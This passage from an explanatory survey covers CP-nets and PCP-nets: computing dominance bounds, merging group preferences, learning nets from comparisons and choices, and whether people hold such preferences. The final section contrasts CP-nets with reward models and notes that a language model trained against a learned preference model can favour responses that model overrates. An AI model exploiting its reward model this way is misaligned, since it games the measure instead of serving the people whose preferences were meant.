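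The exact calculation is much harder with more variables. Bigot and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. It is #P-hard even for some polytrees, where checking dominance in an ordinary CP-net takes only polynomial time. Cornelio and colleagues therefore calculate lower and upper bounds for polytrees with yes/no variables.

The lower bound is a product of probabilities, one for each variable on which the outcomes differ. Each is the probability that the required change is an improvement for at least one relevant combination of parent values. In these combinations, a parent keeps its value if the outcomes agree on it and may take either value if they differ. For the pecans, the lower bound is 0.567, which equals the exact answer. The upper bound is the product for only those differing variables whose ancestors all have the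 same values in both outcomes. Variety is the only such variable here, so the upper bound is 0.6. In a five-variable example from the paper, the true probability is 0.10867, and the bounds are 0.108 and 0.12.

On random PCP-nets with up to seven variables, the lower bound differed from the true probability by at most 0.006 on average. With up to 30 variables, where the team could not compute the exact probability, the lower and upper bounds were 0.1 to 0.2 apart on average. The evidence for the lower bound's accuracy therefore comes only from small nets. The true probabilities also tended to shrink as variables were added, so a small absolute error could still be large relative to the true probability. The team generated its test nets with an approximate method because nobody had worked out how to sample PCP-nets uniformly.

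For a yes/no answer, a program can calculate the lower bound in both directions and choose the outcome with the higher bound. In tests with up to seven variables, this method agreed with the exact probabilities much more often than testing dominance in the most probable CP-net did.

### Merging several people's preferences

A PCP-net can also summarise a group's preferences. In *Reasoning with PCP-nets in a Multi-Agent Context*, Cornelio, Grandi and colleagues (2015) studied a simple method that sets the probability of each rule to the share of people who hold it. They assumed that the variables can be put in a single order in which, for every person, each variable comes after its parents.

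In an adaptation of one of their examples, ten pecan buyers all prefer Pawnees to Schleys. Five want Pawnees shelled and Schleys unshelled, four want the reverse, and one wants everything shelled. In the merged PCP-net, Pawnee is preferred with probability 1, and shelled is preferred with probability 0.6 for Pawnees and 0.5 for Schleys.

| Preference about shelling | Share of buyers | Probability in the PCP-net |
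|---|---|---|
| Pawnees shelled, Schleys unshelled | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pawnees unshelled, Schleys shelled | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both shelled | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both unshelled | 0 | 0.2 |

The merged net gives a probability of 0.2 to "both unshelled", a set of preferences that no buyer has. No PCP-net can reproduce the true shares. To rule out "both unshelled", it would have to make shelled certain for one variety, which would also rule out the preferences of four or five buyers, depending on the variety.

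The summary still gives a sensible recommendation. Shelled Pawnees are the most probable favourite, with a probability of 0.6, and six of the ten buyers like them best. Cornelio and colleagues proved that the best outcome of the most probable CP-net always matches the result of a well-known voting procedure, in which the group decides one variable at a time by majority vote, settling parent variables before their children.

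Comparisons between two options can lose more accuracy. Nine of the ten buyers would take unshelled Pawnees over shelled Schleys, but the merged net gives this a probability of only 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. In the 2021 simulations by Cornelio and colleagues, the average difference between the merged net and the original group was at most 0.047 with up to six variables, but those simulations generated each person's rules independently. In the paper's own example, people who prefer fish to meat often also prefer wine to beer, and a PCP-net with independent rows cannot represent this link.

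## Learning a person's preferences and acting on them

All these methods start from a CP-net. A customer can write her own only if she knows which features affect her preferences about other features. Otherwise a program has to infer the net from her choices, which is also hard.

### Fitting a net to comparisons

Lang and Mengin (2009), in *The Complexity of Learning Separable ceteris paribus Preferences*, showed that learning can be hard even when no feature depends on another. They describe a traveller who makes three choices:

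- a KLM night flight to Heathrow over an Aeroflot day flight to Gatwick
- an Aeroflot night flight to Heathrow over a KLM day flight to Heathrow
- a KLM day flight to Heathrow over a KLM night flight to Heathrow

If her preferences are unconditional, each flight she chose must be better on at least one feature where the two flights differ. The last pair differs only in time, so she prefers day flights. In the second pair she accepted a night flight, so she must prefer Aeroflot. In the first pair she accepted the worse time and the worse airline, so she must prefer Heathrow.

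The puzzle is easy because the last choice settles one feature by itself. Most choices give only an "or" statement, such as "KLM is better than Aeroflot, or night is better than day, or Heathrow is better than Gatwick". This has the same form as a clause in 3-SAT, and Lang and Mengin proved that such choices can encode any 3-SAT problem. It is therefore NP-complete to decide whether some net without dependencies contradicts none of the individual choices. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if every feature has two values and the two options in each choice differ on at most two features.

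A program could instead look for a net that implies every choice. Checking whether such a net exists takes polynomial time for nets without dependencies, but no net can imply some sensible sets of preferences. Suppose someone always prefers being rich to being poor and fine weather to bad, and would rather be rich in bad weather than poor in fine weather. No CP-net implies all of these preferences, because a chain of improvements from "poor, fine" to "rich, bad" would have to include a change from fine weather to bad, which this person never considers an improvement.

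*Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou, 2009) proves that learning CP-nets with dependencies from comparisons is intractable, even under several simplifying assumptions. It also gives an algorithm that works if the comparisons meet certain conditions.

Learning becomes easier if the program can choose its own questions. In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) imagine a household robot that picks evening clothes for its owner, Susan. Six variables describe the clothes, but only the jacket, trousers and shirt matter to her. She likes a red shirt if the jacket and trousers have the same colour, and a white one if they differ.

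Koriche and Zanuttini proved that the robot cannot learn acyclic CP-nets efficiently if it can only propose a complete net and receive a counterexample when the net is wrong, even if each counterexample changes just one garment. Watching Susan dress and correcting the net after each wrong prediction is a version of the same process. If the robot can also ask her about pairs of outfits that differ in one garment, it can learn efficiently. The number of questions grows in proportion to the size of her net but only logarithmically with the total number of variables, so irrelevant features add few questions.

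### Asking a customer about guitars

In *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith (2013) also let the program ask questions, but the pairs it asks about can differ in any number of features, which they consider closer to real decisions. Their example is a guitar shop where guitars have a heavy or light body, are made by Gibson or Fender, and come in gold or red.

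The program first asks for a default preference on each feature, such as "In general, do you prefer a guitar that is red or gold?" This customer prefers heavy bodies, Gibsons and gold. The program then looks for each feature's parents:

1. It starts with no parents and checks whether some preference table fits all the relevant answers so far.
2. If a table fits, the program asks about more random pairs that differ on the feature, rechecking the table each time. Once it has q relevant answers, it accepts the table.
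3. If no table fits, it tries other sets of parents, drawn from the features it has already settled. It tries single parents first, then pairs, and so on up to a fixed limit.

Body and brand have no parents. The customer sometimes chooses gold and sometimes red, so colour must have at least one parent. Neither body nor brand alone explains her answers, but the two together do, because she prefers red only for a light Fender.

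The program always produces an acyclic net, since arrows run only from settled features to unsettled ones. If it cannot settle a feature, it keeps the default. It runs in polynomial time if the number of parents is capped. Guerin and colleagues set the cap at five in their main experiments, conjecturing that most human preferences depend on three to five other features.

They tested the program on simulated customers, each with a random CP-net, and averaged 30 trials for each setting. They compared the learned net with the original on pairs of outcomes, using ordering queries instead of full dominance tests. On each pair, the learned net could agree with the original, disagree or be indecisive. The table gives the results for nets with as many arrows as variables.

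| Variables | q | Agreement | Disagreement | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 20 | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 | 10 | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| 8 | 20 | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| 12 | 10 | 65% | 2% | 34% |
| 12 | 20 | 42% | 1% | 58% |

The learned nets rarely contradicted the originals, but with twelve variables they often left pairs unranked. The score excludes pairs that the original net did not rank, so it doesn't penalise a learned net for ranking them.

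Asking for more evidence made the twelve-variable nets worse. Guerin and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its training data and then predicts badly. But an overfitted net should make more wrong predictions, and disagreement fell from 2% to 1%. The nets agreed less often almost entirely because they were undecided more often.

Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. They set the program's limit on parents too low, which makes a net too simple rather than too complicated. For dense seven-variable nets, lowering the limit from five parents to one cut agreement from 90% to 25% and raised indecision from 7% to 71%, while disagreement barely changed. Too many questions produced the same pattern.

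Features that keep their defaults could cause both results. In a net without arrows, an ordering query gives a clear answer only if every feature on which two options differ favours the same option. Two random options with twelve yes/no features differ on six of them on average. If each of the six were equally likely to favour either option, the chance of all six favouring the same one would be 1 in 32.

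More questions could leave more features unsettled, because a table can fail on each new answer. Some answers were also misleading, because the simulated customers used ordering queries too and so sometimes stated a preference that their own nets did not imply. Such a customer would have chosen the meat when asked about the two incomparable dinners. Guerin and colleagues say that it is rare for every feature to keep its default, but they don't report how many features did, so we can't tell from their figures whether more questions left more features unsettled.

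### Learning from mistakes and from free choices

Real customers also contradict themselves, and then no net fits all their answers. In *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search*, Allen, Siler and Goldsmith (2017) therefore looked for the net with the best score. A net gains a point for each observed choice it implies, loses one for each choice it reverses, and gets nothing if it leaves the two options incomparable. They allowed each variable at most one parent, which makes dominance testing easy and so keeps scoring fast.

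Their program starts with a random net and changes one table or one arrow at a time. It usually moves to the best of the neighbouring nets, but 30% of the time it picks a neighbour at random, so that it doesn't get stuck. When it stops making progress, it starts again from another random net.

The test used 100 comparisons at a time from random nets with 10, 15 or 20 variables, with 4%, 8% or 16% noise. The learned nets implied a modest share of the comparisons, though on average at least 75% of the share that the original nets implied. They usually contradicted fewer comparisons than the originals did, but they may have done so by fitting the noise, because the team scored them on the same noisy comparisons that the program had learned from.

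A customer who orders from a full menu reveals more about her preferences than she would by choosing between two options. With ten optional toppings, there are 1,024 possible pizzas, so her order shows that she prefers one to the other 1,023. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Optimal Choices* (Siler 2017), a master's thesis supervised by Goldsmith, describes an algorithm that learns from such orders and accounts for any unavailable toppings.

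These choices are easier to fit than comparisons. In an acyclic net, every topping that the customer was free to choose must have its best value given its parents, so her order fixes one row in each of those toppings' tables and leaves no "or" statements to resolve. Siler proved that the algorithm finds a suitable acyclic net whenever one exists, and that it runs in polynomial time if the number of parents has a fixed limit.

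Predicting other preferences was harder. Siler simulated 100 users choosing among items with ten yes/no features, where a user's preference on each feature depended on at most two others. CP-nets learned from only five choices, the smallest sample, mostly predicted the users' preferences worse than random CP-nets did. Predictions improved with more choices, up to 80, but more slowly when few features were fixed in advance. In that test, each feature had a 10% chance of being fixed, so about 35% of the choices had no constraints. A user choosing freely picks the same favourite every time, so these choices repeated the same information.

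Siler concluded that the results were discouraging for cases like the pizza shop, where a program sees a few orders from a very open menu. The algorithm also fails completely if a customer's orders are inconsistent, for instance because she wanted a change.

### Do people have preferences like these?

Simulated users always have an underlying CP-net, and Guerin and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed the same of real users. Boutilier and colleagues had expected people to write down their own CP-nets. Goldsmith's list of publications, *Judy Goldsmith's Papers, By Topic*, includes tools for this approach, from an online preference tool in 2002 to a graphical CP-net editor in 2016.

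Later evidence made direct entry look less promising. According to Siler, recent studies suggested that non-experts often struggle to write a CP-net that matches the preferences they claim to have, let alone their choices. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith cite psychological research in which thinking about the reasons for a preference often made people less satisfied with what they chose. They also cite a survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi and then rated them. In 68% of cases, the ratings implied a different order from the ranking they had given minutes earlier.

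Such inconsistency makes conditional preferences hard to detect, but it does not show that people lack them. Suitable data are also scarce. In a 2016 tutorial, Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi noted that there were no databases of CP-nets. In *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling* (2015), Allen, Chen, Goldsmith and colleagues argued that predicting past choices is not enough to validate a model of preferences. They called for controlled experiments on people and designed one. In *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* (2017), Labernia, Yger and colleagues described a learning algorithm that tolerates contradictory answers and tested it on real and synthetic data.

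A deeper objection is that some people's preferences may be circular. A consistent CP-net cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported such preferences among Harvard undergraduates choosing between gambles. *A Model for Intransitive Preferences* (Saarinen, Tovey and Goldsmith, 2014) allows for them by giving each pair of options its own probability that one is preferred to the other. The favourite is the option most likely to win a round-robin tournament among all the options.

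This model can represent circular preferences, but it is less compact than a CP-net because it needs a probability for every pair of options. The simplest exact calculation goes through every possible set of match results. With ten options, there are 45 matches and about 35 trillion sets of results. Saarinen and colleagues found a fast way to bound the answer only for the case where both options in every match are equally likely to win.

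Their paper also discusses a rival explanation of Tversky's results, that people switch between several consistent rankings. Someone might prefer soup when it rains and salad when it's sunny. A PCP-net, which spreads probability over several CP-nets, would suit such a person better than a single CP-net. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and argued that none gave unambiguous evidence of circular preferences. Economists have since used response times to identify circular preferences that they could not explain as noise, so the dispute continues.

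### Choosing on someone's behalf

Guerin and colleagues said the purpose of learning preferences is decision support, in which an agent has to find out what its user wants before it can help. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith imagined a delivery robot that chooses sandwiches for busy subscribers from a limited selection. Suppose the robot has one cheese and one ham sandwich left, and runs out of time while searching for a proof that the subscriber prefers the cheese. The unfinished search doesn't show whether a proof exists.

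If a full search finds no proof in either direction, the two sandwiches are incomparable. Siler lists three things that incomparability can mean, and each calls for a different response:

- The subscriber has no preference, so the robot can bring either sandwich.
- She has a preference that the program doesn't know, so it should ask her.
- She has a preference that a CP-net cannot express, like the preference for money over good weather. The program can ask, but it has to store her answer somewhere else.

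Checking the model itself for contradictions is less of a problem in practice, because the learning programs of Goldsmith and her co-authors produce only acyclic nets. Acyclic nets are always consistent, but a consistent net can still be wrong about the person. Acyclic nets also cannot represent the diner who wants food and wine to match and has two equally good meals in mind. A system that accepts cyclic rules could represent him, but it might be unable to certify that his rules are free of contradictions.

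Researchers have also used CP-nets to compare a person's preferences with ethical principles. In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable proposed storing ethical priorities in a second CP-net and measuring its distance from the user's own. If the two nets are close, the system follows the user's preferences; otherwise it moves down the user's ranking until it reaches an option close enough to the best one in the ethical net. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge when cutting in line is acceptable. The answers depended on the circumstances, and the team proposed an extension of CP-nets to represent these judgements.

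### Language models and single scores

Language models offer another way to collect preferences. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, a 2025 paper on allocating university courses, presents a method in which students describe their preferences in their own words and a language model answers comparison questions on their behalf. With direct prompting, the model's answers were often inaccurate when the descriptions were long, but prompting it to reason in structured steps reduced the errors. The method does not use CP-nets, but a language model could similarly answer some of the questions used to learn a CP-net.

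A stand-in also has to recognise when a description doesn't answer a question. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can do this, using some questions that the stated preferences answer and some that they leave open.

Developers of language models often represent human preferences with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to give each response a single score. Comparing two responses then takes little computation, since a program only has to check which score is higher. Preferences based on these scores can't be circular, so there is no consistency problem to solve.

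But a single score cannot express incomparability. The guitar customer prefers a light gold Gibson to a light red one. Her CP-net doesn't rank either of them against a heavy gold Fender, because the Gibsons have the better brand and the Fender has the better body. If equal scores stood for incomparability, both Gibsons would need the same score as the Fender, so the scores could not show that she prefers the gold Gibson to the red one.

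A more general preference model gives a probability for each pair of responses instead of a score for each response. Like the tournament model of Saarinen and colleagues, it can represent cycles of preference. But a probability of 0.5 still doesn't show whether people are indifferent, divided or unable to compare the two responses.

Errors in CP-nets and reward models also have different effects. In the guitar experiment, a poorly learned net mostly gave no answer, which could prompt a system to ask another question. A reward model gives a score even where it has little evidence. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) warns that training a language model against a learned preference model can amplify the preference model's errors by favouring the responses it overrates. However, a reward model can score any piece of text, while a CP-net needs a fixed list of features before a system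 can ask the first question.
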